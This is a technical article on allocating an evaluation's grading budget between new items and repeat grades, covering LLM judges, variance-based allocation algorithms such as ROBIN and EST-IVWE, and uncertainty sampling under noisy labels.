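Suppose a long agent task costs 9 dollars to run and 1 dollar per grade. With 1,300 dollars, the evaluator can grade 130 tasks once, for a standard error of 4.4 percentage points, or 100 tasks four times, for 3.6 points. The table also shows that using half or twice r* grades per task raises the variance by only 11% for the same budget, so rough pilot estimates of σ² and τ² are good enough.

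If items are costly in every category and r* is at least one, the best share of the money for a category is proportional to w(τ√a + σ√g). In the agent example, the contested category gets 57% of the money, which is closer to an even split than the earlier 61%. The split is more even because much of the money now pays for new items, and item scores vary equally in both categories.

The formula assumes that each repeat grade comes from a newly drawn grader. For repeated calls to one LLM judge, the previous section's example replaces σ² with 0.06 and τ² with 0.18, so r* falls from 4 to 1.7 when a = 9g.

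### A fixed benchmark or a sample of possible items

The calculations above treat items as a sample from a much larger population. Sometimes the evaluator wants only the average over a fixed benchmark of N items. If m of those items get r grades each, the variance is

$$\tau^2\left(\frac{1}{m} - \frac{1}{N}\right) + \frac{\sigma^2}{mr}$$

The subtracted τ²/N does not depend on how the evaluator divides the budget, so r* stays the same as long as ungraded items remain. Once every item has a grade, any further grades are repeats. The first term is then zero, so τ no longer matters, and the best total number of grades for each category is proportional to wσ.

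If a benchmark has 100 clear and 100 contested items, and the usual 1,000 grades all cost the same, the contested items now get 80% of the grades, or eight each, and the clear items get two each. This same split raised the variance by 16% when the target was a wider population. Here it reduces the variance by 26% compared with five grades for every item, because the number of grades per item should now be in proportion to σ, which is four times as large for contested items.

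The resulting standard error is 0.8 percentage points for the average over these 200 items. When the same grades are used to estimate the average over the wider population of items, the standard error is 2.3 points, and even infinitely many repeats couldn't bring it below 2.1. Grading 1,000 different items once each would lower it to 1.3 points. An evaluator therefore has to choose which average to report before deciding on repeats.

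Many benchmarks fix the prompts but not the responses. Each new response makes a new item, so the evaluator can also grade another response to a prompt that already has one. This averages out the system's own variation as well as some of the grading noise.

### What studies of real ratings found

Several groups of researchers have used real ratings to test whether it is better to add items or raters, and their recommendations differ widely. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) had professional translators mark errors in translations of 181 documents by 15 English-to-German systems and 13 English-to-Chinese systems. Three translators rated each output. The researchers then simulated smaller studies by drawing from these ratings, and measured how often a repeated study would give the same order for systems that the original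 had found to be significantly different. Rating n documents once gave consistently more stable rankings than rating n/2 documents twice.

Riley and colleagues ranked systems by their averages, drew new documents for each simulated study, and measured effort only by the number of ratings. Under those conditions the formula with a = 0 favours new items whatever the noise, although they write that the choice depends on whether raters or documents cause more noise. Their result is therefore good evidence that the algebra holds for real ratings, but it doesn't show what to do with a fixed set of documents. They also cite Graham and colleagues, who concluded in 2015 that reliable scores for single translated segments require at least 15 ratings from non-expert raters. Translation evaluation can thus need one rating per item to rank systems but at least 15 to score a single item.

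Evidence from emotion labels also supports spreading grades over more items. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (Wen, Zhang and Tan, 2026) used three collections of dialogue in which three annotators labelled the emotion of each turn. A model predicted one annotator's hidden vote from the others, and in all three collections the second vote it was given improved the prediction less than the first. On IEMOCAP, giving the model one other vote typically multiplied the probability it assigned to the hidden vote by 1.79, and adding a second multiplied it by another 1.25. The gains were smaller on the task-oriented dialogues of EmoWOZ, at 1.20 and 1.07.

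Wen and colleagues then compared spreading votes evenly with collecting all three votes for some turns and none for the rest. The even spread did better in all 15 combinations of collection and budget, 14 of them significantly. However, the goal was to predict the votes on the next turn of the dialogue rather than to estimate an average, and under the concentrated plan some of those predictions had to be made without any votes. The comparison therefore supports grading every item at least once, but is weak evidence on whether to collect two or three grades per item. A learned rule that directed votes to the turns where they were expected to help most did better than the even spread on two collections, but not on EmoWOZ, where the available features hardly predicted which turns needed more votes.

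Two studies of model comparisons recommend many more raters. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) fitted a simulation to ratings of toxic and offensive posts and used it to compare a near-perfect model with a slightly worse copy. When they measured each model's mean absolute error against the average human rating, the same total number of ratings gave stronger evidence with as many as 100 raters per item than with fewer. Even with 1,000 items, a significant result required at least 25 raters per item. When they instead counted how many items each model won, using more items with fewer raters per item worked better.

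Grading noise averages out in a pass rate but not in a mean absolute error. Suppose a contested answer has an item score of 0.8 and a model predicts 0.8 exactly. Against a single pass/fail grade, the model's error is 0.2 if the answer passes and 0.8 if it fails, an average of 0.32. A model that wrongly predicts 0.9 has an average error of only 0.26, so it looks better. Adding more items like this one would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong conclusion. With 100 grades of the answer, the exact model's average error drops to about 0.03 and the other model's to about 0.10. Mean absolute error needs repeat grades that a pass rate doesn't, because each item's error depends on an accurate item score.

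Pandita and colleagues found that the best number of raters also depends on whether the simulation keeps track of who gave each rating. On DICES, the conversation-safety data set from the previous section, the best number for mean absolute error was 40 raters per item when the simulation drew new raters for each item. When the same raters judged every item, the best number was 100, the largest they tried, so the true optimum could be higher. For accuracy, which compares majority votes, the best number was 40 in both cases.

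Part of the increase probably comes from leniency, which only more graders can average out. But adding graders to each item uses up grades that could go to new items. Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 grades for the contested category and graders' leniency has a variance of 0.01, as assumed earlier. The standard error of the category average is 4.5 percentage points if ten graders all judge the same 100 items, but 1.8 points if 100 graders each judge ten different items, so that each item gets only one grade. An evaluator who wants an average should therefore recruit as many graders as they can afford to train and spread them across different items.

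The size of the rater pool affects these simulations too. On a set of toxic comments with only five raters each, Pandita and colleagues found that one rating per item worked best when the metric was accuracy. But a simulation that draws 100 ratings from five people mostly repeats the same votes, so it can't show the benefit of 100 different raters. When they cut DICES to five raters, its results resembled those for the toxic comments.

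Both groups also compared a model with an artificially damaged copy. In the simulations by Pandita and colleagues, a fixed share of the copy's responses was changed at random. This spread its disadvantage across all the items, which makes a few items look sufficient. On DICES, the smallest budget that gave a significant difference in mean absolute error was 1,000 ratings, with 100 raters for each of ten conversations. Real systems tend to differ more on some items than on others, and ten conversations could easily miss the items that separate them. The translation systems that Riley and colleagues compared had real differences of this kind, so their result is the better guide for evaluators who compare averages.

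## Estimating each item's own score

Some evaluations need a reliable score for every item. A developer may want to drop the worst responses from a training set, or a reviewer may want to look up any single answer later. The list of items is then fixed, so the evaluator only decides how many times to grade each one.

In the earlier benchmark of 100 clear and 100 contested items, dividing 1,000 grades equally gives each item five. The standard error is then 0.045 for a clear item's score and 0.179 for a contested item's. The number of grades that should move from clear items to contested ones depends on how the evaluator combines the errors of the 200 scores.

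### Making the largest error small

The standard answer goes back to *Active learning in heteroscedastic noise* (Antos, Grover and Szepesvári, 2010), which aims for equally precise estimates of the averages of several options, such as factory machines whose products inspectors sample. A preprint of the paper, *Active Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2009), explains that because nobody knows which option someone will later ask about, the cautious aim is to minimize the largest expected squared error.

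That error is σ²/n for each item. If one item has a larger σ²/n than the rest, moving a grade to it lowers the maximum, so the best allocation makes σ²/n equal everywhere. With a budget of B grades, item i gets

$$n_i = B\,\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

Since σ² is 0.16 for contested items and 0.01 for clear ones, the contested items should get 16/17, or 94%, of the grades.

Saha and colleagues apply this to LLM judges with an algorithm called ROBIN, which assumes that the evaluator knows every σ²:

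1. For each item, divide σ² by the number of grades it has so far.
2. Grade the item with the largest result. An item without grades counts as infinite, so every item gets one grade before any gets two.
3. Repeat until the budget runs out, then report each item's average.

In the example, the first 200 grades go to the 200 items, one each. A clear item then has a σ²/n of 0.01, and a contested item has 0.16. A contested item's σ²/n falls to 0.08 after two grades and 0.053 after three, and reaches 0.01 only after sixteen. So the other 800 grades all go to contested items, which end up with nine each. Contested items get 90% of the grades instead of 94% because the formula would give each clear item 0.6 grades, and each item must have at least one.

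Saha and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no item's score among K items is off by more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{B}\,\ln\frac{2K}{\delta}}$$

The theorem leaves out the factor of 2, but its proof includes it. An even split would replace the sum of the σ² with K times the largest σ², so ROBIN improves most on an even split when a few items are much noisier than the rest. For the example, the formula gives 0.55 at 95% confidence.

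This guarantee does not hold for pass/fail grades. Graders misjudge one clear item in a hundred, and ROBIN grades each clear item once. With 100 clear items, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets a wrong grade, which puts that item's estimated score off by 0.99. The proof assumes that large errors are about as rare as they would be under normal noise with variance σ². Clear items violate this assumption because their errors are nearly always tiny, which keeps the variance small, but the occasional wrong grade produces an error far larger than normal noise with that variance would plausibly produce.

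This table compares four ways to spend the 1,000 grades, using the item scores from the example (0.99 or 0.01 for clear items, 0.8 or 0.2 for contested ones):

| Grades per clear / contested item | Standard error, clear | Standard error, contested | Average squared error | Expected largest error among the 200 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 / 5 | 0.045 | 0.179 | 0.0170 | 0.50 |
| 3 / 7 | 0.058 | 0.151 | 0.0131 | 0.44 |
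| 2 / 8 | 0.071 | 0.141 | 0.0125 | 0.49 |
| 1 / 9 | 0.100 | 0.133 | 0.0139 | 0.76 |

ROBIN's allocation has the smallest standard error on its noisiest items but the largest actual error. An evaluator who has pass/fail grades and cares about the largest error should give every item at least three grades, so that one wrong grade can't decide a score.

### When the evaluator doesn't know the variances

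An algorithm that estimates each item's variance as it goes has the starvation problem from the previous section. If an item's first grades happen to agree, the item looks noiseless and gets no more grades. Antos and colleagues' algorithm, GAFS-MAX, prevents this with forced grading. After t grades in total, if some item has fewer than about √t grades, the algorithm grades that item next. Otherwise, it grades the item with the largest estimated σ²/n. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its excess error over the ideal allocation shrinks as t^(−3/2), while the ideal error shrinks as 1/t.

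These results apply to large budgets. In a simulation by Antos and colleagues with two pass/fail options, whose pass rates were 0.8 and 0.9, an even split did better than GAFS-MAX for roughly the first 1,700 samples. Having many items delays any benefit even more, because with K items, forced grading takes up the first K(K + 2) grades. On the 200-item benchmark, GAFS-MAX would split its first 40,400 grades evenly.

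*Upper-Confidence-Bound Algorithms for Active Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Carpentier, Lazaric and colleagues, 2015) replaces forced grading with an upper bound on each item's variance, similar to the safeguard described for categories in the previous section. In its first algorithm, the margin above the estimated variance depends only on the number of grades, so an item whose grades never vary still collects many more than it needs. The second algorithm uses a margin that shrinks faster when the estimated variance is small, and it tracks the ideal number of grades better. Items with very little noise should then no longer increase its error, but Carpentier and colleagues could show this only for normal noise. The errors in an item's average and its estimated variance are independent under normal noise but not with pass/fail grades, where an item that looks noiseless by luck also has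 a wrong average.

ROBIN-HOOD, Saha and colleagues' algorithm for unknown variances, works the same way. It first grades every item equally often, then runs ROBIN with an upper bound in place of σ²:

$$\bar V_i = \frac{\hat\sigma_i^2}{1 - \sqrt{4\ln(4KB/\delta)/n_i}}$$

They tested it on 1,000 responses from HelpSteer2, a data set with human ratings of helpfulness, correctness, complexity and verbosity. Two small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 nano, rated each response 30 times per attribute on a scale from 0 to 4. The simulation then drew grades from these stored ratings. Largest errors, averaged over 50 runs, looked like this for two of the eight combinations of judge and attribute:

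| Judge and attribute | Budget | Even split | ROBIN-HOOD | ROBIN (knows σ²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano, helpfulness | 50,000 | 0.413 | 0.265 | 0.263 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, helpfulness | 100,000 | 0.291 | 0.220 | 0.187 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, helpfulness | 50,000 | 0.383 | 0.314 | 0.321 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, helpfulness | 100,000 | 0.265 | 0.255 | 0.203 |

ROBIN-HOOD had a lower error than the even split in all eight combinations, by 16% to 36% at 50,000 grades and by 4% to 29% at 100,000. Saha and colleagues conclude that it needs about half as many grades for the same error, but this holds in only four combinations. In the other four, ROBIN-HOOD's error at 50,000 grades was 6% to 22% higher than the even split's at 100,000.

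The advantage shrinks as the budget grows, which is odd because more grades should bring ROBIN-HOOD closer to ROBIN. At 50,000 grades its error was at most 10% above ROBIN's, but at 100,000 it was 12% to 33% above. A likely cause is that some items stop receiving grades. The upper bound is a multiple of the estimated variance, so when the estimate is zero, the bound is zero too. Suppose a judge gives a response a 4 in 95% of calls and a 0 in the rest. The warm-up took about 20 grades per item, and there is a 36% chance that all 20 are 4s. ROBIN-HOOD would then never grade the response again, and its score would stay 0.2 too high, which is close to the largest errors measured at 100,000 grades. When Saha and colleagues shortened the warm-up to about 11 grades per item, the error levelled off and by 50,000 grades was no better than the even split's.

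For the settings used in the 50,000-grade test, the theorem requires a much longer warm-up of about 385 grades per item, or 385,000 in all. The test therefore shows that the method can work with a shorter, tuned warm-up, but the theorem doesn't cover that case. Both the test and the theorem treat the judge's average as the true score, so a consistent bias in the judge doesn't count as an error.

Five grades per item are too few to estimate 200 separate variances by any of these methods, but an evaluator can still run ROBIN's simple rule with each category's pooled σ² from the pilot.

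### Other ways to add up the errors

Minimising the sum of squared errors instead of the largest error makes n proportional to σ rather than σ². The same rule applied to the average of a fixed benchmark, so contested items again get 80% of the grades, with two grades per clear item and eight per contested item. This allocation has the lowest average squared error in the first table above.

Both targets belong to one family. For errors e₁ to e_K, the p-norm is (Σ|e_i|^p)^(1/p). It equals the sum of absolute errors when p = 1 and approaches the largest error as p grows. A higher p puts more weight on the worst items, so it moves more grades to the noisy ones:

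| Error norm p | Grades in proportion to | Contested share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (absolute errors) | σ^(2/3) | 72% |
| 2 (squared errors) | σ | 80% |
| 4 | σ^(4/3) | 86% |
| ∞ (largest error) | σ² | 94% |

*An active learning framework for multi-group mean estimation* (Aznag, Cummings and Elmachtoub, 2025) derives the same family. It takes the norm of the variances, so its p is half of the p in this table. Its algorithm also uses upper bounds on the noise, and the guarantee for the largest error no longer gets worse when one group has very little noise. The paper shows that not knowing the variances does less harm when minimizing a finite norm than when minimizing the largest error. Near the best allocation, a small mistake in the shares raises the sum of squared errors in proportion to the square of the mistake, but raises the largest error in proportion to the mistake itself. As the budget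 T grows, the bound on the relative excess error shrinks as (log T)/T for finite norms, but only as √((log T)/T) for the largest error.

### Choosing among several judges

Judges differ in price as well as in noise. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) works out which judge should grade each item. The best way to average grades from different judges is to weight each grade by 1/σ², where σ² is the variance of that judge's grades on the item. Each grade then adds 1/σ² to the precision of the score, so a dollar spent on a judge that costs c dollars per grade adds 1/(cσ²). The best judge for an item is therefore the one with the lowest cσ², and adding grades from any other judge wastes money unless its cσ² is equally low.

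For example, on a ten-point scale one judge might cost 1 cent and have a variance of 4 on a difficult item, while another costs 3 cents and has a variance of 1. Cost times variance is 4 for the first judge and 3 for the second, so the more expensive judge is better. On an easy item where both have a variance of 0.5, the products are 0.5 and 1.5, so the cheaper judge is better.

With the best judge assigned to each item, the share of the money that an item gets is proportional to

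$$\left(c\,\sigma^2\right)^{p/(p+2)}$$

The exponent is 1/2 for squared errors and 1 for the largest error. With a single judge, dividing out the cost gives the exponents in the table above.

The rule assumes that all judges' grades average out to the same item score, so a cheap judge with a steady bias looks like good value. With pass/fail grades, the assumption also implies that judges differ only in cost. Two judges who both pass an answer with probability s have the same variance, s(1 − s), so the rule always picks the cheaper one.

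For unknown variances, Lee and colleagues propose EST-IVWE (the second half stands for inverse-variance weighted estimator):

1. Collect N₀ grades from every judge on every item, and compute the standard deviation σ̂ of each set.
2. Add the same margin u to every σ̂.
3. Treat σ̂ + u as the true standard deviation, choose a judge for each item, and divide the remaining budget by the formula above.
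4. Compute the scores from the new grades only, so that the luck that made an item look quiet doesn't also distort its score.

The margin is an optimistic estimate in the sense that researchers on adaptive sampling use the word: it assumes that an item may be noisier than it looks, and so worth more grades. If scores run from 0 to R and there are K items and J judges, then

$$u = R\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_0-1}\,\ln\frac{4KJ}{\delta}}$$

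ROBIN-HOOD's bound multiplies the estimate by a factor, so an estimate of zero stays at zero. Adding a margin u fixes this by raising that estimate to u. Saha and colleagues could multiply because they assumed normal noise, for which the relative error of an estimated variance depends only on the number of grades. This isn't guaranteed for scores on a bounded scale. To estimate a small σ to within, say, 50%, the evaluator would need a number of grades proportional to 1/σ², without knowing σ beforehand.

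With a large enough budget, EST-IVWE estimates the true scores as accurately as an evaluator who knew the variances from the start, apart from error terms that shrink faster than the main error. Lee and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

The theorem applies only to very large budgets, though. On the 200-item benchmark with one judge and 95% confidence, it requires about 110,000 grades, or 550 per item. With three exploratory grades per item, the margin is 3.1, while the standard deviation of a pass/fail grade can't exceed 0.5. Because the margin is so much larger than the estimates, the contested share of the remaining grades falls from 94% to 54%.

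EST-IVWE had lower errors than an even split in Lee and colleagues' experiments, which included HelpSteer2 responses rated by three judges at equal prices. A variant that assumes normal noise and drops the margin did as well or better, even though the scores were bounded. On HelpSteer2 the errors levelled off above zero, which Lee and colleagues note may be because the judges' averages differed from the consensus score.

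### Taking account of what the category already reveals

All of these methods estimate an item's score using only its own grades. But an evaluator who has run a pilot knows something about an item before grading it. In the example, contested items' scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The following calculation, which is new and not from the papers above, shows how this knowledge changes the allocation for squared errors.

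Suppose item scores in a category have mean μ and variance v. (In the example v is the between-item variance, τ².) After n grades with average ȳ, the best estimate of the item score is a weighted average:

$$\hat s = \frac{n\,\bar y + (\sigma^2/v)\,\mu}{n + \sigma^2/v}$$

Knowing an item's category is therefore worth σ²/v grades, which is 0.11 for a clear item and 1.8 for a contested one. A contested answer that passes its only grade gets an estimated score of 0.68, not 1.

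The variance that remains after n grades is

$$\frac{v\,\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + n v}$$

This is exact if scores and noise are normal. Otherwise, it is the mean squared error of the weighted average, as long as the items in a category are equally noisy.

The evaluator wants the smallest possible total of these variances over all items. Treating n as continuous, a little more grading of an item reduces its variance at the rate

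$$\frac{v^2\sigma^2}{(\sigma^2 + n v)^2}$$

At the best allocation, this rate is the same for every item that gets any grades, because otherwise moving grades to the item with the higher rate would help. Writing the common rate as 1/m² and solving for n gives

$$n = \max\left(0,\; m\sigma - \frac{\sigma^2}{v}\right)$$

The n must add up to the budget B, which determines m, and a larger budget gives a larger m. An item gets no grades until m exceeds σ/v. Above that threshold, the item's number of grades plus σ²/v, the number of grades that the category information is equivalent to, is proportional to σ.

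On a small budget, noisy items get nothing. The first grade of a clear item reduces its variance from 0.09 to 0.009, while the first grade of a contested item reduces it only from 0.09 to 0.058. In whole grades, the best allocations for the benchmark are:

| Total grades | Per clear item | Per contested item | Contested share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 300 | 1 | 2 | 67% |
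| 500 | 1 | 4 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 8 | 80% |

By 1,000 grades, the allocation is the same with or without the prior knowledge, because eight grades of a contested item are more informative than its category. The share stays near 80% at larger budgets.

The number of grades can also fall as the noise rises. The formula peaks at σ = mv/2 and returns to zero at σ = mv. Suppose scores on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 10 points in each of three categories, and the noise has a σ of 10, 20 and 40 points. With m = 0.5, an item in these categories gets 4, 6 and 4 grades. The noisiest items get fewer grades than those in the middle category because each grade gives so little information about them. If the budget grows from 14 to 49 grades for every three items, one from each category, they get 9, 16 and 24, so the number of grades rises with the noise again.

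Differences between items matter as much as noise. If contested scores had a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 0.3, knowing that an item is contested would be as informative about its score as 16 grades, and the contested share of the 1,000 grades would drop from 80% to 49%. Regrading would mostly confirm that each contested answer is close to the category average.

### When noisy items deserve most of the grades

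For squared errors, heavy regrading of noisy items is right if the budget allows more than σ²/v grades for each of them. Above that threshold, the formula gives noisier items more grades. In the example, the threshold is about two grades per contested item. An evaluator with less than one grade per item should grade the clear items first and report something close to the category average for the contested ones.

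The largest-error target calls for heavy regrading whatever the budget. Setting the remaining variance of every item to the same value C gives

$$n = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{C} - \frac{1}{v}\right)$$

If v is the same in all categories, n is proportional to σ² for any budget, so the contested share is 94% before rounding, even when a grade of a contested item gives the evaluator very little information. The prior knowledge lowers the errors but does not change the shares.

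With 1,700 grades, minimising the largest error means giving each clear item one grade and each contested item sixteen, whereas minimising the average squared error means giving them about four and thirteen. The first allocation lowers the typical error on contested items from 0.104 to 0.095, but its average squared error over the whole benchmark is 36% higher. It makes sense if any single item may later matter on its own, as Antos and colleagues assumed. If someone will use the scores together, as when a developer ranks responses for training, average squared error is usually the better target.

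An evaluator who only needs to know whether most graders would pass each answer has a different reason to regrade contested items. With majority votes, five grades per item would give about 5.8 of the 200 answers the wrong verdict. Three grades per clear item and seven per contested one would reduce that to 3.4, and one and nine would reduce it to 3.0. The one-and-nine split does well by this measure because a rare wrong verdict on a clear item counts no more than any other, however far off the score is.

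## Choosing items by uncertainty, and when that chases noise

Some evaluators grade only part of a large suite and train a model to predict the remaining grades. They can choose which items to grade with uncertainty sampling, which selects the items whose predicted grades are least certain. Lewis and Gale introduced this method for text classification in 1994. It works well when predictions are uncertain because the model has seen few similar items, but it can use most of the grading budget on items with noisy grades when the uncertainty comes from disagreement among graders.

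### Three measures of uncertainty

Raj and Bach (2021), in *Convergence of Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning*, describe the measures in common use:

- Least-confidence selection picks the item whose most probable grade has the lowest probability.
- Margin selection picks the item with the smallest gap between its two most probable grades.
- Entropy selection picks the item with the largest value of −Σ p ln p, where the sum runs over the possible grades.

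Suppose a response can pass, partly pass or fail. A model predicts these grades with probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% for response A, and 40%, 30% and 30% for response B. Margin selection picks A because its top two grades are equally likely. Least-confidence and entropy selection pick B because its probability is spread more widely. With pass/fail grades, all three methods pick the item whose predicted pass rate is closest to one half.

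In the running example, an ungraded contested item has a predicted pass rate of 50% and an ungraded clear item has one of 89%, so all three measures rank contested items higher. The variance of the next grade, for instance, is 0.25 for a contested item and 0.10 for a clear one. Grading the contested items doesn't change this ranking, because the variance of their next grade never falls below the noise variance of 0.16. On the benchmark of 100 clear and 100 contested items, the rule would therefore assign all 1,000 grades to contested items.

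The waste grows as the budget is used up. Uncertainty about the item score makes up 36% of a contested item's variance before any grading but only 8% after ten grades. *CAAL* (2026) presents a method for choosing training data in atmospheric modelling that addresses the same problem. It explains that the model's uncertainty from limited data shrinks over the rounds, so later selections are more likely to follow noise.

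Raj and Bach prove an upper bound on the error rate of linear classifiers that use a form of margin selection. If a linear boundary separates the classes perfectly, the bound shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of items the algorithm has seen. Noisy labels add a term to the bound that is proportional to the noise and doesn't shrink as n grows. The actual error could still keep falling, since this is only an upper bound.

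### Subtracting the noise

An evaluator can avoid this trap by subtracting the noise from the total. Let y be the next grade and θ whatever the model is trying to learn, such as an item score or the weights of a classifier. The entropy of the next grade splits into two parts:

$$H(y) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[H(y \mid \theta)] + I(y;\theta)$$

The expected entropy given θ is the aleatoric part. The epistemic part is the mutual information I(y; θ), which measures how much the grade should reduce uncertainty about θ.

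Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) proposed picking the item with the highest mutual information in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*. They named the rule BALD, for Bayesian active learning by disagreement, because the score is high when plausible versions of the model make confident predictions that contradict each other. They explain that the subtraction is unnecessary when there is no noise or, in regression, when every item is equally noisy, because total entropy then gives the same ranking as BALD. On many of their real data sets, entropy selection did as well as BALD, which they took as a sign that those data had little noise. Entropy selection did badly on an artificial data set with a block of noisy points at the class boundary.

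In the running example, θ is the item score. If scores and noise are normally distributed, the first grade of an item provides

$$I = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\left(1 + \frac{\tau^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The first grade provides 1.15 nats for a clear item and 0.22 for a contested one (a nat is the unit of information when using natural logarithms). BALD therefore starts with the clear items, whereas selection by total variance starts with the contested ones. The gap is smaller with pass/fail grades, because a pass/fail grade can provide at most 0.69 nats. For the item scores assumed in the example, the first pass/fail grade provides 0.29 nats for a clear item and 0.19 for a contested one.

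Under the normal model, BALD is close to a rule that simply counts grades. After n grades of an item, the next one provides

$$I = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\left(1 + \frac{1}{n + \sigma^2/\tau^2}\right)$$

so BALD picks the item with the smallest n + σ²/τ². As the previous section showed, σ²/τ² is the number of grades that knowing an item's category is worth, which is 0.11 for clear items and 1.8 for contested ones. BALD gives every clear item two grades before any contested item gets one, and then alternates between the categories.

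This table compares the resulting allocations of 1,000 grades. The errors are for score estimates that take the category into account.

| Selection rule | Grades per clear / contested item | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Largest total variance | 0 / 10 | 0.052 |
| BALD | 6 / 4 | 0.015 |
| Even split | 5 / 5 | 0.013 |
| Best for squared error | 2 / 8 | 0.011 |

BALD avoids the large loss from never grading clear items, but it does slightly worse than an even split. It ranks items by mutual information, which depends on the proportion by which a grade reduces the remaining variance. Halving the small variance of a clear item therefore counts as much as halving the much larger variance of a contested item, although the second reduces squared error far more. When the goal is accurate scores, noisy items can need most of the grades, so BALD can't replace the allocation formulas.

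The epistemic score should also match what the model is for. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) compared several epistemic scores for choosing training labels, and the best one measured disagreement about the most probable label. Suppose every plausible version of a model puts an answer's pass rate between 60% and 90%. The majority verdict is a pass anywhere in that range, so an evaluator who only needs the verdict can skip that answer.

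*Beyond the Loss Curve* (Khorasani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an estimate of how much a perfect split could gain. The researchers generated images from a model that let them compute the correct label probabilities exactly, then picked training images by the distance between those probabilities and the classifier's predictions. For the same number of labels, picking by distance improved accuracy 1.6 times as much as entropy selection did, and it needed 47.8% fewer labels to reach the same intermediate accuracy. A real selection rule is unlikely to match this, because the distance is the classifier's actual error, and computing it requires the answers that the evaluator is trying to obtain.

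### When most of the pool is noise

Khosla, Chew and colleagues (2022) showed how badly uncertainty sampling can fail in *Understanding and Improving Neural Active Learning on Heteroskedastic Distributions*. Their simplest test, Four-Moons, has four crescent-shaped groups of points, one for each class. Labels are correct in three groups and random in the fourth. Least-confidence selection took nearly all its points from the random group and ended with a test accuracy of 53.67%. LHD, the paper's own method for noisy data, reached 84.68%.

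They then added images with random labels to two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 (photographs of objects and animals) and SVHN (house numbers), until 80% of each pool was noise. The three benchmarks differ in what the noisy images look like:

- In Noisy-Blank, they are all the same black image.
- In Noisy-Diverse, they are 100 different solid colours, each with labels drawn at random from three options.
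- In Noisy-Class, they are repeated pictures from one real class, with labels drawn from all the classes.

Each selection rule started with 2,000 labels and bought 1,000 more in each of ten rounds. These are the results for SVHN with Noisy-Class:

| Selection rule | Share of clean images among those selected | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 20% | 53.9% |
| Least confidence | 10% | 30.0% |
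| Margin | 8% | 38.5% |
| BALD | 13% | 43.1% |
| BADGE | 90% | 60.0% |
| Coreset | 100% | 65.5% |
| LHD | 77% | 66.0% |

Least-confidence and margin selection did worse than random selection in nine of twelve tests across the two collections and three benchmarks. But on Noisy-Diverse, least confidence beat random selection in both collections.

BALD's result matters more because BALD is supposed to ignore noise. When the noise was a single black image, it mostly did, and 69% of the images it picked from SVHN were clean. With Noisy-Class, the share fell to 13%, below the 20% that random selection would give. A likely reason is that a neural network can memorise each picture's random label. Different plausible networks then disagree about similar pictures, so the noise looks like uncertainty that more data could reduce.

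Khosla and colleagues tested three remedies. The first was to choose a varied batch of images. Coreset repeatedly picks the image furthest from those already chosen, as measured by the network's internal features, while BADGE combines variety with uncertainty. Both methods rarely picked noisy images, but Khosla and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly because the benchmarks contain few distinct noisy images. Contested medical answers would probably be more varied, and so harder to avoid this way.

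LHD, the second remedy, compares the current network with a running average of its earlier versions. The two differ most on images that the network is still learning. They soon agree on images with random labels, because the network settles early on a poor fit. LHD picks a varied batch from the images where the two differ greatly.

The third remedy trains the network on unlabelled images. After each round, it takes the images the network is most confident about, treats the network's predictions as correct, and trains on distorted copies of those images. On CIFAR-10 with Noisy-Class, this raised accuracy from 27.0% to 49.8% for least-confidence selection, from 32.1% to 43.1% for random selection, and from 40.4% to 64.3% for LHD. Least-confidence selection had been worse than random selection and was now better.

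Khosla and colleagues deliberately made this noise extreme, and they call the benchmarks highly simplistic. A random label provides no information about its image. In grading, the equivalent would be a category where every response has a score of one half, so τ is zero and no grade can separate good responses from bad ones. Grades on contested items in the running example are more informative, because four in five graders judge each item correctly.

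### When the noise is milder

In *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, Uy (2026) tested margin selection with labels that were wrong less often. The study used three public data sets of numerical measurements, on breast tumours, banknotes and telescope signals. A simple classifier, logistic regression, started with 20 correct labels and received five more at a time, up to 120. Uy compared margin selection with random selection at nine error rates from 0 to 30%, running each comparison 100 times.

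The errors came in two forms. In one, every label had the same chance of being wrong. In the other, Uy used a separate model to identify difficult examples and gave their labels a higher chance of being wrong. That chance always stayed below 45%, so even the hardest examples were more likely to be labeled correctly than incorrectly.

Uy scored the classifiers by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, over all budgets from 20 to 120 labels. With correct labels, margin selection beat random selection by 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points. Its average advantage stayed positive on all three data sets at every error rate up to 30%.

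On the breast-tumour data, concentrating the errors on difficult examples reduced margin selection's advantage over random selection by 0.8 to 1.3 points more than evenly spread errors did, at error rates from 2.5% to 20%. At 30%, margin selection finished 0.24 points behind random selection, with a confidence interval from −1.33 to +0.91. Uy found no such reduction on the other two data sets after correcting for the number of tests.

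Difficult examples could do harm because margin selection collects more wrong labels or because errors near the class boundary are especially misleading. To separate these explanations, Uy compared concentrated errors with evenly spread ones, matching the average share of wrong labels that margin selection had collected. Concentrated errors did no significant extra harm after statistical correction, and on the telescope data they did significantly less harm at two error rates. This suggests that an evaluator should worry mainly about how many wrong labels the rule collects, which repeat grades or better graders can reduce. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) takes the better-grader approach, with an algorithm that assigns labellers to uncertain examples according to their ability. The algorithm outperformed entropy and random selection with randomly assigned labellers on every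 data set tested.

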